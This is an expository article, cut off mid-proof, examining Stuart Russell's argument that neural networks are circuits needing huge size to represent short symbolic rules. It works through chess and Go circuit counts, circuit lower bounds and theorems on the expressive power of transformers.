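# Can neural networks learn what symbolic languages state briefly? Circuit size, rule length and the limits of deep learning

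## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the method behind almost every prominent AI system of the past decade, from programs that label photographs to the language models inside chatbots. Engineers arrange simple numerical units in layers to form a network, show it many examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs are right. In symbolic AI, an older tradition, people write knowledge down as sentences of a logic or lines of a program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, thinks that a trained network cannot learn some of the things a logic or a program can state, or can learn them only with an impractical amount of resources.

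Russell said in March 2025, in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, that present approaches "all involve training large feedforward circuits" and that "Circuits have fundamental limitations as a way to represent concepts." A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations that an input passes through once, with no loops. Russell's reason is that a circuit must be enormous to represent certain concepts even approximately, and then amounts to "a glorified lookup table", a list of cases instead of a rule. Filling the list takes vast amounts of data and still leaves gaps, which Russell says is why ordinary human players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

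### Chess in three languages

Russell made the core of this argument before he applied it to deep learning. In his 2014 article *Unifying Logic and Probability*, he wrote that the expressive power of first-order logic "leads to concise—and hence learnable—models". He illustrated this with the rules of chess, which he estimated fill one page in first-order logic, 100,000 pages in propositional logic, and 10³⁸ pages in the language of finite automata, where one has to list every possible state of the board and every state that may follow it.

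Anyone who looks up these numbers is likely to find different ones, because the web edition of *Unifying Logic and Probability* prints 10⁰, 10⁵ and 10³⁸ without superscripts, as "100 pages", "105 pages" and "1038 pages". Russell's slides for a Paris lecture of the same title show the figures correctly and list the assumptions of 32 pieces, 64 squares and about 100 moves.

The saving comes from variables. In first-order logic, On(p, c, x, y, t) can mean "piece p of colour c is on square x, y at move t", and a rule can then be stated once for all values of the five letters. In propositional logic, each combination is a separate symbol with no internal parts, such as WhiteKingOnC4@Move12 on the slides, so the rules must include that symbol, the one for move 13, and so on through the whole game.

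In 2014 Russell was criticising Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows showing how one influences another. They have a fixed set of variables, each with a fixed range of values, so he described them as "a propositional formalism, like Boolean circuits". He called the rules of chess "beyond them". Presumably he meant in practice, since his own estimate implies that a propositional version is possible, though long. He proposed instead a language that joins first-order logic to probability, and hardly discussed neural networks. By 2025 the comparison with circuits, a passing remark in the 2014 article, had become the main criticism, and it was now directed at neural networks.

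### One rule, written several ways

A rule much simpler than those of chess can illustrate the terms. Suppose that on an 8 × 8 board, no two adjacent squares (squares that share a side) may both hold a piece.

Propositional logic is a language of statements about named particulars, joined by "and", "or" and "not". It can have a symbol for "a1 holds a piece" and another for "a2 holds a piece", 64 in all, but it cannot express "for every". The rule must therefore be written as a long conjunction: not both a1 and a2, not both a1 and b1, and so on through all 112 adjacent pairs. First-order logic adds objects, relations between them, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists", so it can state the rule in one line: for every x and every y, if x is adjacent to y, then x and y do not both hold a piece. A fair count would add a line to define adjacency from row and column numbers. Logicians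 call the step from the one line to the 112 statements grounding, which means replacing a rule that has variables with a copy for each combination of particular objects.

The circuit looks much like the grounded version. It has 112 "and" gates that each detect one forbidden pair, 111 "or" gates that merge their outputs into a single signal, and a final "not" gate, for a total of 224 gates. For a 19 × 19 board, the size used in Go, the same construction takes 1,368 gates, while the first-order sentence stays the same.

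A program is a finite text of instructions that may use variables, loops and recursion (a procedure that calls itself), so one line can apply to inputs of any size. Here the program would loop over the squares, check each one's neighbours, and report a violation if two pieces are side by side. Turning such a program into a circuit for one size of board requires a separate copy of the loop's body for each repetition. This process, called unrolling, expands loops in the same way that grounding expands quantifiers.

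The example is weak evidence for Russell because the number of gates grows only in proportion to the number of squares, and 1,368 gates are very few for a network with billions of weights. His argument needs rules whose circuits grow far faster. The example does show that a circuit can express the rule for a board of fixed size. Every yes-or-no function of a fixed number of binary inputs has some circuit, though in the worst case it amounts to the complete lookup table. A circuit may lack succinctness, which compares the length of the shortest description of something in one language with that in another. It also works only for the board size it was built for.

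The "size" of a network can also mean either its number of gates or its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. These measures can differ because of weight sharing. A convolutional network, the kind long standard for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position, much as a program reuses one line. It therefore need not learn the 112 detectors for the adjacency rule one at a time, and a larger board requires more operations but no more learned weights. Such a network has many gates but a short description, perhaps not much longer than the program's. The transformer, the architecture of current language models, is a stack of layers in which each position draws information from other positions by a mechanism called attention. It also shares weights across positions, although each layer ordinarily has its own.

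Weight sharing solves the problem only for repetition that somebody foresaw. Russell's article gives an example from the history of Bayesian networks. Suppose that several houses have burglar alarms, and that an earthquake in the region can set them off. With two houses in one region and three in another, the network has twelve variables, and in a propositional language somebody must enter each of them by hand. Researchers got tired of this and wrote ordinary programs with loops to build the networks, but Russell observes that nobody regarded the loop as something a learning algorithm might produce. In convolution, too, the designer supplies the loop over squares and training fills in its body. That loop may be of little help if a regularity repeats in some other way, such as along a chain of links whose length varies from case to case.

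### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from circuits to the failures of AI systems has five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. *A trained network is a circuit.* For one pass through a standard feedforward network this is true by definition, and theorems about particular architectures establish what such a pass can compute. It is less obvious for a complete system. A language model may write a chain of thought, intermediate text that it then reads before it answers, and in that case the same circuit runs over and over on a growing text. That is a loop. Recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier state back in as input, have one built in.
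2. *Some regularities that have short rules need very large circuits.* This is a matter for calculation and for complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation a problem requires. A large number is not enough by itself. The 100,000 pages of chess are an estimate for one way of writing the rules out, and a cleverer circuit might be much smaller. The premise needs a lower limit on the size of every circuit that does the job.
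3. *A larger encoding takes more examples to learn.* In Russell's phrase of 2014 this whole premise is packed into the word "hence". Learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs, can test it, provided that one first settles whether gates or description length is the size that counts.
4. *Training therefore yields an approximation that is right in common cases and wrong in rare ones.* Here the evidence is experimental. Researchers train networks on tasks with a known short rule and check for length generalization, correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. They also open up trained networks to find out what they encode, and search for blind spots in strong game-playing programs.
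5. *General-purpose systems built on such networks inherit the limit.* What counts for this is how language models behave, including those that can write a program and have a computer run it. A model that can write the short program has no need to contain the large circuit.

Four separate questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether a network can express a rule, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it. The second is how large the encoding has to be. The third is whether the rule is learnable, meaning that training reaches such a setting with feasible data and computation. Training may well fail to reach a setting that exists. The fourth is whether a whole system can get around a limit of the network inside it by working in steps or writing code. A proof that no small circuit computes some function does not settle what a chatbot with access to a Python interpreter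 can compute. Similarly, a chatbot's mistake in a long multiplication is poor evidence about the size of the smallest circuit for multiplication.

Russell's statement to Live Science is also stronger than the premises strictly require, because it includes the words "even approximately". Some functions need a large circuit to compute without error but only a small one to compute correctly on nearly all inputs. For example, if a rule has a simple default and a complicated exception that hardly ever applies, a small circuit that ignores the exception would score very well on a random test. Russell holds that, for the concepts he has in mind, even a good approximation needs an enormous circuit. Approximation matters more than exactness to somebody who sells an AI system, and results about exact computation do not establish Russell's claim about it.

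### Who holds what

By early 2026, Russell was contrasting circuits with programs. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a website's summary of his interview on the AI Futures podcast that February, he called programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits" and complained that the field has trained almost nothing but circuits since 2012. In his view, more data and computing power have hidden the limits of this approach. He also does not expect reasoning models, which spend extra computation exploring lines of reasoning before they answer, to overcome those limits.

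The phrase "more expressive" needs some care. If the inputs have a fixed length and the program is sure to finish, unrolling it always produces a circuit with the same behaviour, so the program can't compute anything that a circuit can't. The program's advantages are that it is shorter (succinctness) and that it also works at the next length up (reach). How much these advantages matter for learning remains to be shown under the third premise.

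The same summary reports the claim that a current system may need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. Russell takes this as a sign that the learning mechanism is inferior. The figure seems rhetorical, since the summary names no task for which anyone measured it.

Many researchers share his doubts about scaling, though not necessarily for the same reasons. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research, written by a panel that included Russell. One of its seventeen chapters is on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can learn and work as well as people can across all kinds of tasks. That December Russell discussed AGI with the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Eric Horvitz in a video, AIhub's *AAAI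 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). For the report, the association surveyed 475 people, 67% of them mainly affiliated with universities and about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025).

The result that made headlines was that 76% of respondents thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science presented this as a verdict on large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a broader question, about existing AI systems in general. Someone could answer "unlikely" to that question because they expect data or money to run out, or because they think intelligence needs a body, without having any opinion about circuits. The answers also reflected the mood at the time. Live Science listed the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 among the signs of a plateau, but OpenAI released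 the model that August.

Another survey question, closer to Russell's argument, was what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more. Only slightly over 55% of respondents took up the questions on reasoning, so that group may be about 160 people. Yet only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The survey is very weak evidence for any of the five premises, since it had no question about circuit size, but it does show that Russell's conclusion was not eccentric in early 2025.

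People often confuse Russell's complaint with a related one about variables from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. Marcus argues that the mind can hold a rule such as "the output is the same as the input" and apply it to anything, whereas a network learns associations among the particular items it was trained on. For example, if a plain feedforward network learns to copy eight-digit binary numbers from examples that all end in 0, it will probably still write 0 in the last place when given a number that ends in 1, because no training example required that output unit to produce a 1.

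Circuit size does not explain this failure, since a circuit that copies eight digits is just eight wires. So Marcus could be right about variables even if Russell were wrong about circuit size, and vice versa. A fair defense of the network is that the examples fit "copy seven digits and write 0" exactly as well as they fit "copy". The data cannot decide between these two short rules, so the result depends on which one the learner prefers, and people strongly prefer the general one.

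Marcus (2020) extended the criticism to language models. He found that when GPT-2 was asked where some dry cleaning was, it answered with a location, but the wrong one. He wrote that most of the field was working on better tools for "function approximation" and larger training sets, when it needed a more stable foundation. GPT-2 was a small model from 2019 and its errors are no guide to the models of 2026, so his diagnosis has to be tested against newer evidence.

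Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton take the other side. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and *Deep Learning for AI*, the article that accompanies their award lecture, is partly a defence of doing without symbols. They point out that a symbol in a logic has no internal structure and gets its meaning only from its relations to other symbols. A network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and similar things get similar vectors. The main benefit, they write, is "automatic generalization". If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are nearly the same, whatever the network learns about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule about weekdays.

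They would also reject the comparison to a lookup table, in which no entry helps with any other. They believe deep networks work well because each layer combines the features of the layer below in many different ways, so that one intermediate result serves many purposes. In their account, attention goes further and lets networks "dynamically choose which inputs they operate on". This begins to resemble a variable, because the weights determine what to look for and the input determines the value.

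None of this fully addresses Marcus's example. A network can generalize from Tuesday to Thursday because the two are similar, but copying has to work for items that resemble nothing in the training data. In 2021 the three authors still listed this among the open challenges, along with tasks that people solve by a deliberate sequence of steps. The camps disagree less here than their slogans suggest. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus, Marcus quotes Bengio as wanting to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning and causality. Bengio was later one of the outside contributors to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

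Bengio and his co-authors differ from Russell mainly over why current systems need so much data. They agree that the need is great but look for its cause in the training signal. A label chosen from N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits about the world, or about ten bits for a thousand categories, and a reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) conveys similarly little. They suggest that people learn to drive in a few hours of practice because years of watching the world have already taught them most of what they need. If they are right, a system's need for many examples is not evidence that circuits are a poor language for concepts, since a learner that wrote programs would also need many examples if it started from nothing. Telling the two explanations apart requires tasks in which the short rule is known in advance and years of watching the world give no advantage.

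## How large a short rule becomes as a circuit

Russell's slides give page counts for chess but not the arithmetic behind them. A simple calculation comes close to his middle figure, though he may have reasoned differently.

### Chess

In first-order logic, the rule for when a player may move a piece in chess needs variables for the piece's type and colour, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and the move number. There are six types, two colours, 64 squares for each end of the move and, on Russell's assumption, about 100 moves. Grounding the rule produces one copy for each combination of these values, or 6 × 2 × 64 × 64 × 100 = 4,915,200 copies. At 50 copies to a page, they fill 98,304 pages, close to Russell's figure of 100,000.

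The close match is partly luck. The slides assume 32 individual pieces, and writing a copy of the rule for each one, instead of for each of the twelve kinds, would fill about 262,000 pages. But most of the copies are for moves that no piece can make, such as a knight's jump from a1 to h8. On an empty board, the six types have only 3,808 possible pairs of squares for each colour. Writing out only those would take about 15,000 pages, although each entry would be longer, since a rook's move depends on every square in between. Russell claimed only a rough size, and all of these totals are within a factor of seven of it.

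Much of the total comes from the move number, which a neural network mostly doesn't need, because a bishop moves the same way on move 12 as on move 13. Without the move number, the rule has 49,152 copies, which fill about 980 pages. Removing the impossible moves as well leaves about 150 pages. A chess program normally gives its network one position at a time and advances the game with an ordinary loop outside the network, so the network needs only the shorter version.

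Russell's largest figure, 10³⁸ pages for the table of positions and their successors, depends on how many positions there are. Gourion (2022) proved that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal chess diagrams are possible without promotion (the exchange of a pawn that reaches the last rank for a stronger piece). With about 35 legal moves in each, the table would have at most 1.4 × 10³⁹ entries and fill about 3 × 10³⁷ pages, or twice that if it also recorded whose turn it was. That is close to Russell's number, but he published his eight years earlier, so he must have got it another way. If promotion is allowed, the table is much longer. In a post on a chess-programming forum, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp reached the estimate in the title by testing a random sample of two million positions.

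A table of 10³⁸ pages could never exist, but that figure doesn't count against neural networks, because a circuit can be far smaller than the table. A circuit can receive a chess position as 768 yes-or-no inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square, and a gate can respond to two of them and ignore the rest. Russell's slides put circuits beside propositional logic, at 100,000 pages. Five million statements at a few gates each would make a circuit of perhaps twenty million gates, which is small compared with a network with billions of weights.

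### A group of stones in Go

Chess is not the best case for Russell's argument, because no rule of movement reaches further than the width of the board. Go has a rule with a much longer reach. Players place stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, and stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures the whole group at once by filling the last empty point beside it. To find out whether a stone is in danger, a player has to know which stones belong to its group, however far the group winds across the board. Two clauses define this:

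1. A stone is in the same group as itself.
2. If x is in the same group as y, and z is a stone of the same colour next to y, then x is in the same group as z.

The rule is recursive because its second clause uses "in the same group" to define "in the same group". The size of the board does not appear in the rule.

To unroll the rule into a circuit, we mark one stone and let the mark spread. At each step, a point gets a mark if it holds a stone of the right colour and a neighbour is already marked. With two-input gates, a point in the middle of the board needs three "or" gates to combine its four neighbours' marks, an "and" gate to check the colour, and another "or" gate to keep any mark it already has. At five gates for each of the 361 points, a step takes 1,805 gates. The mark needs at most 360 steps to spread through a group, so 649,800 gates are always enough for this. No group needs all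 360 steps, because a line of stones that filled the board would touch itself and create short cuts. But a line that runs along every second row, with single stones joining the rows, has 199 stones and takes 198 steps from end to end. Checking whether the group has an empty point beside it takes about as many gates as one more step.

This circuit is small but very deep, because a signal may have to pass through 1,440 gates one after another. A method called repeated squaring gives a shallower circuit. It starts with a table of all pairs of points, marking each pair that is either the same point twice or two touching stones of the same colour. Two points are connected within two steps if some point is connected to both of them within one step. Applying the same test to each new table gives connections within four steps, then eight, and after nine rounds 512, which is more than enough. Each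 round checks every choice of two end points and a middle point, which takes 361³ = 47,045,881 "and" gates and nearly as many "or" gates.

| Method | Question answered | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a mark from one stone | Which stones are in its group? | 649,800 | 1,440 |
| Spread a mark from every point | Which pairs are in the same group? | about 235 million | 1,440 |
| Repeated squaring | Which pairs are in the same group? | about 846 million | 90 |
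| List every route | Are two opposite corners in the same group? | over 9 billion | 2 |

Squaring makes the circuit for the all-pairs question sixteen times shallower and less than four times larger. The last row is for a circuit with only two layers. If a gate may take any number of inputs, such a circuit can have one "and" gate for each possible chain of stones between the corners and a single "or" gate that combines them. There are 9,075,135,300 chains that only go up or to the right, and each needs its own gate because it might be the only complete chain on the board. This circuit does amount to a lookup table, but only because it is limited to two layers.

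A program that loops stores the step only once. Every point also performs the same computation, so the program needs only the five gates, a way to find a point's neighbours, and an instruction to repeat until nothing changes. An ordinary convolutional network reuses the same weights at every point but has separate weights for each layer, so training must find the same step again in every layer.

The circuit for the Go rule is small but deep. Neural units are more powerful than gates, and one unit can replace all five gates. If the unit gives the point's colour a weight of 5 and gives the point's own mark and each neighbour's mark a weight of 1, the total reaches 6 exactly when the colour is right and at least one mark is present. But spreading a mark along the winding line still takes 198 layers if each layer covers one step.

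### What variables cost

In their lecture notes *Non-Regular Languages and Uniformity*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) prove the general result behind the chess calculation. A first-order rule can be written with all its quantifiers at the front. If there are k quantifiers and n objects, the first quantifier becomes a single gate with n inputs, an "or" gate for "there exists" or an "and" gate for "for every". Each input comes from a gate for the next quantifier, which also has n inputs, and so on through all k quantifiers. At the bottom, a few gates check the rest of the rule for each of the nᵏ combinations of objects. The circuit has roughly nᵏ gates, and its depth depends on k but not on n.

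For a fixed rule, the circuit grows polynomially with the number of objects. If the rule has three variables, doubling the number of objects multiplies the circuit's size by eight. Adding a variable increases the size more. For example, the chess rule for draws by repetition compares the positions at two different moves. A game of 100 moves has 4,950 pairs of positions, and with 768 inputs per position, the rule needs 3.8 million comparisons, nearly as many as the whole rule of movement.

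nᵏ is an upper bound, and rules about neighbours usually stay far below it. Downey's slides *First-Order Logic*, adapted from Russell's, give the example "pits cause breezes in adjacent squares". The rule involves two squares, but grounding it takes n sentences rather than n², because a square has at most four neighbours.

Rossman proved in *On the Constant-Depth Complexity of k-Clique* that shallow circuits cannot always avoid this growth. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all joined to one another. In a network of n points, a circuit can find one with about nᵏ gates by testing every set of k points. Rossman showed that circuits of any constant depth need more than n to the power k/4 gates, which is more than n²⁵ for cliques of 100 points. Even the best exponent therefore grows in proportion to k, the number of variables in the rule.

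This is the sort of lower limit that Russell's second premise requires, but it has two weaknesses as support for him. First, it applies only to circuits whose depth stays fixed as n grows. Rossman notes that a similar limit for circuits of any depth would imply that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. For functions that a program can compute in reasonable time, the best lower limits proved for unrestricted circuits are only a few times the number of inputs. Second, nobody has a fast program for finding large cliques either. The rule is short to state, but a computer takes an extremely long time to follow it.

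### What recursion costs

The Go rule does not fit the pattern of nᵏ gates at a fixed depth, because plain first-order logic cannot express the rule for boards of every size. *A simple proof that connectivity of finite graphs is not first-order definable* (Gaifman and Vardi, 1985) proves the underlying fact in two pages.

In *Logic and Complexity*, Dawar proves that first-order logic cannot express connectedness. Dawar places n points in a row and joins each point to the one two places further on, then joins the last point to the second and the last but one to the first. Six points give two separate rings, 1-3-5 and 2-4-6, while seven give a single ring, 1-3-5-7-2-4-6. The graph is connected exactly when n is odd, and first-order logic can describe how to draw it. A first-order sentence for "connected" would therefore yield one for "the number of points is even". No such sentence exists,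 because a sentence with a fixed number of quantifiers cannot distinguish a very long row from one that is a single point longer. Dawar's *Topics in Logic and Complexity* lists both evenness and connectedness as properties that are easy to compute but beyond first-order logic.

Database researchers ran into the same problem. In the 1970s many of them regarded a query language as "complete" if it matched a version of first-order logic that Edgar Codd had proposed, but such a language could not express whether one place is reachable from another through any number of links. As Neil Immerman recounts in *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time* (1982), Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman pointed this out in 1979 and proposed adding a form of recursion, an operator that applies a rule repeatedly until it adds nothing new.

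The comparison with circuits is a problem for Russell if "first-order logic" is taken literally. Barrington and Maciel also prove a converse of their result, which says that if the logic may use any relations between input positions, its rules express exactly what circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Without recursion, then, the logic can express the same functions as a very shallow kind of circuit, and the two differ only in length.

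There are two easy repairs. For a single board size, a short sentence in plain first-order logic can express connection. "Connected within 512 steps" means that some point is within 256 steps of both ends, and nine nested halvings cover the whole board. For boards of every size, one can add a recursion operator or, as Russell's chess rules do, include a time variable. An axiom can then state that a point has a mark at step t + 1 if it had one at step t, or if it holds a stone of the right colour and a neighbour had a mark at step t. Each axiom is first-order, and together they work like a loop. It therefore seems fair to read Russell's claim as being about logic with recursion, or about programs, the term he has used more recently.

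The running time of any program also limits the size of the circuit it needs. In *Relations Among Complexity Measures* (1979), Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer proved that a computation of T steps can be converted into a circuit of about T log T gates. For a million steps, that is about twenty million gates, times a constant. The obvious method takes about T² gates because it copies the machine's entire memory at every step, since the part the program will use isn't known in advance. Pippenger and Fischer first rearranged the computation so that the machine uses its memory in the same order for every input. This increases the number of steps by a factor of about log T, but each step then needs only a few gates. Their proof is for Turing machines, which read and write on tapes, and the overhead is somewhat larger for an ordinary computer.

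This theorem is a serious problem for the simplest version of Russell's argument. If a program computes a concept quickly, some circuit of moderate size computes it too for inputs of a given length, so the concept can't require an exponentially large circuit. The circuit can still be vastly larger than the program's text, but it is never vastly larger than the program's running time.

### Where the cost is exponential

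A short rule can still need an exponentially large circuit if the circuit has to be shallow. The standard example is parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on. Suppose a circuit has one layer of "and" gates feeding into a single "or" gate. Each "and" gate must depend on every input, because changing an input it left out would change the right answer without changing the gate's output. Each gate therefore turns on for only one pattern. For 361 inputs there are 2³⁶⁰ odd patterns, so the circuit needs more than 10¹⁰⁸ gates.

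With one more layer, about ten million gates are enough. The circuit divides the inputs into 19 blocks of 19, computes the parity of each block, and combines the results. With no limit on depth, a chain that updates a running parity needs fewer than 1,500 gates.

McAllester (2020), in *Representing Functions with Deep Circuits*, credits Johan Håstad with the 1987 proof that parity circuits of any bounded depth must be exponentially large. Rossman describes the result as the last in a series, after work by Miklós Ajtai, by Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and by Andrew Yao. For n inputs and depth d, the size is roughly 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)), with a constant in the exponent. For the 361 points of a Go board, n^(1/(d−1)) is 361 at depth two, 19 at depth three and less than 2 at depth ten. The theorem matters for very large inputs or very few layers, but its bound is weak at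 the depths and board sizes of a Go program.

This result also does not apply directly to neural networks, because it concerns "and", "or" and "not" gates. A neural unit can switch on when at least a given number of its inputs are on. Suppose there are 361 such units, the first of which needs at least one input to be on, the second at least two, and so on. An output unit then only has to add their signals with alternating plus and minus signs to get 1 if the number of inputs that are on is odd and 0 if it is even. McAllester mentions a result closer to deep learning by Matus Telgarsky (2016), who found conditions under which shallow networks need exponentially more parameters than deeper ones.

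Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made an early form of Russell's complaint in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, using connectedness as the example. They studied machines in which many detectors each examine a small part of a picture, and a single unit adds up their weighted outputs and compares the total with a threshold. A figure made of three long parallel bars shows why such a machine fails. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the upper or the lower one, and the figure is connected only if the two links go to different bars. If no detector can see both ends, the total is a left-hand score plus a right-hand score. The totals for the two connected figures then add up to the same number as the totals for the two disconnected ones, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

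Minsky and Papert also proved a version of the theorem for detectors that can each look at a limited number of points anywhere in the picture, and they noted that a simple step-by-step procedure decides connectedness with very little memory. Russell drew the same contrast between circuits and programs half a century later. But their theorems concern machines with only one layer of adjustable weights. The mark-spreading circuit for Go uses small local detectors throughout and succeeds because it has many layers.

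Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) showed that almost every function of n yes-or-no inputs needs a circuit with about 2ⁿ/n components, even with no limit on depth, because there are far more functions than small circuits. The same counting argument applies to every other language. Twenty inputs have 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible functions, while a page of 3,000 characters can hold at most about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different texts. Almost none of Shannon's functions have a short rule in first-order logic or Python, so they are not examples of what Russell has in mind.

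Some functions have a short rule but need an enormous circuit. One example is the first function, in numerical order, that no circuit below a certain size computes. A short program can find it by trying every smaller circuit, but even for a dozen inputs the program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Any program for such a function must be slow because, by Pippenger and Fischer's theorem, a function that needs a huge circuit also needs a long computation. A more natural example may be whether White can force a win from a particular chess position. Given the rules of chess, this takes only a line or two to define, but nobody knows a small circuit or a fast program for it.

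So Russell's second premise is true if "short" refers only to the text of the rule, but false if the rule must also be quick to apply and "very large" means exponentially large. Many rules, like the one for groups in Go, fall in between. Their circuits are thousands of times larger than the rules themselves but still small enough to be practical.

### Gates and information

Even a very long circuit may contain little information. Listing the 649,800 gates of the mark-spreading circuit, with each gate's type and two inputs, takes about 27 million bits. But a program of a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, can print the whole list, because each gate's inputs follow from its step, its point and its place among the five gates used for that point at that step. Similarly, Russell's loop for burglar alarms can generate a network for any number of houses from a few lines.

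Complexity theorists call this regularity uniformity. Barrington and Maciel explain that a family of circuits is uniform if some machine can take the size of the input and produce the circuit for that size. In one of the strictest versions, the machine does not have time to write out the circuit and must compute the details of individual gates from their numbers. The Go circuits seem regular enough to satisfy a condition of this kind. A circuit made by unrolling a short program always has a short description, which consists of the program and the instructions for unrolling it, so a large number of gates does not by itself show that a concept is complicated.

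Russell can reply that the short description is of no use to a learner that cannot exploit it. Training normally adjusts weights rather than writing a program that prints a circuit, and the number of weights to adjust depends on which ones the designer has tied together. The single unit that replaces five gates has six weights and a threshold, and using it at 361 points for 198 steps takes 71,478 units. If all points and steps share the same weights and threshold, training has to find only seven numbers. If the points share them but each layer has its own set, as in a convolutional network, there are 1,386. If nothing is shared, there are about 500,000. If the designer also hasn't specified which points are neighbours, so that every unit receives every mark and every colour, there are about 52 million. All four networks can compute the same function with the same number of units.

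## What theorems say about transformers and recurrent networks

People often reply to claims like Russell's with the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved independently in 1989. In its usual form, the theorem is that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes that there is also a version for transformers.

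The universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the number of units. For a function of yes-or-no inputs, a network can satisfy the theorem by having a separate hidden unit for each input pattern that should produce a "yes", but such a network is a lookup table, like the two-layer circuit for parity. So the theorem shows that networks can express any rule for inputs of one fixed size, which Russell does not deny, but it does not show how large the encoding must be. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) trace this omission to the habit of treating a function as a black box, and ask instead how large a network must be to compute a given function.

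### One pass through a transformer

More informative theorems fix a transformer's weights and number of layers and let the input length, n, grow. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. The class of problems that such circuits solve is called TC⁰.

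The proof turns each layer into a circuit. Attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from up to n positions. Adding n short numbers takes many threshold gates but only a few levels, however large n is. The rest of the layer handles each position separately and is also shallow, so a fixed number of layers makes a circuit of fixed depth. The circuits are also uniform, because a machine with very little memory can print the circuit for any given input length.

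The theorem assumes that every number inside the network has about log n bits, enough to hold a position or a count. Real chips use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, but 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions. More precision would not help much, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical use. Less precision makes the network weaker. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that if the number of bits stays constant as n grows, one pass stays within constant-depth circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Håstad's theorem then rules out parity for long inputs. With log n bits, the network can count and can compute parity.

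Most of the other exclusions depend on conjectures:

| Problem | One pass cannot solve it for all lengths if |
|---|---|
| Running any given finite automaton | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ (two-input gates, logarithmic depth) |
| Deciding whether two points of a graph are connected | TC⁰ is smaller than L (logarithmic memory) |
| Solving linear equations, or following a set of if-then rules to its consequences | TC⁰ is smaller than P (polynomial time) |
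| Deciding whether a propositional formula can be true | TC⁰ is smaller than NP |

Nobody has proved any of these, although most complexity theorists expect them to hold. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC⁰ = P remains possible, which would mean that shallow threshold circuits of polynomial size could compute anything a program can compute in polynomial time.

The entry about if-then rules matters most for symbolic AI. A rule of the form "if a and b, then c" is a Horn clause, and drawing conclusions from a set of Horn clauses means applying them repeatedly until nothing new follows. The survey's section on logic explains why this is hard for a transformer in one pass. TC⁰ contains exactly what first-order logic can express with arithmetic on positions and a quantifier for "most". P contains exactly what first-order logic can express on ordered inputs with a recursion operator. So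 a transformer in one pass has everything that plain first-order logic has, but it seems to lack recursion, which plain first-order logic also lacked when describing groups of stones in Go.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits are asymptotic, so a transformer may easily solve any of these problems when n is small. The limits also concern exact answers, and extend to approximate ones only where a separate proof shows that approximation is hard. The theorem supports the first premise of Russell's argument, that one pass is a circuit, and adds that the circuit is shallow, but it gives no gate count for a 19 × 19 board.

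They also speculate that any architecture parallel enough to train at today's scale will have similar limits. They say the restriction might also help learning by ruling out many functions, but that they have no evidence for this.

### A theorem that favours transformers

The results so far concern what a transformer can compute. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies how briefly a transformer can express a computation, and its main theorem conflicts with Russell's claim.

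In these theorems, size means description length, not the number of gates. A language here is a set of strings. One kind of description is exponentially more succinct than another if it can describe some series of languages in size s, while the other kind needs size at least about 2 to the power of s, or of some fixed root of s. One such series is enough, so the advantage need not be typical.

The transformers in the proof use unique-hard attention, a simplification in which each position scores the others and copies information only from the one with the highest score. Ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost position. The main comparison is with linear temporal logic, which adds "since" and "until" to propositional logic. Engineers use it to describe how a system should behave over time. The proof builds a small transformer that accepts only extremely long strings.

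1. *A counter.* The string consists of blocks, each with an N-bit number, a letter and the separator #. With four bits, it starts with 0000, a letter and #, then 0001, a letter and #, and goes on to 1111. At each #, attention selects the previous #, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. For ten bits, the shortest string that passes has 12,288 symbols, but the network needs only a few operations for each bit.
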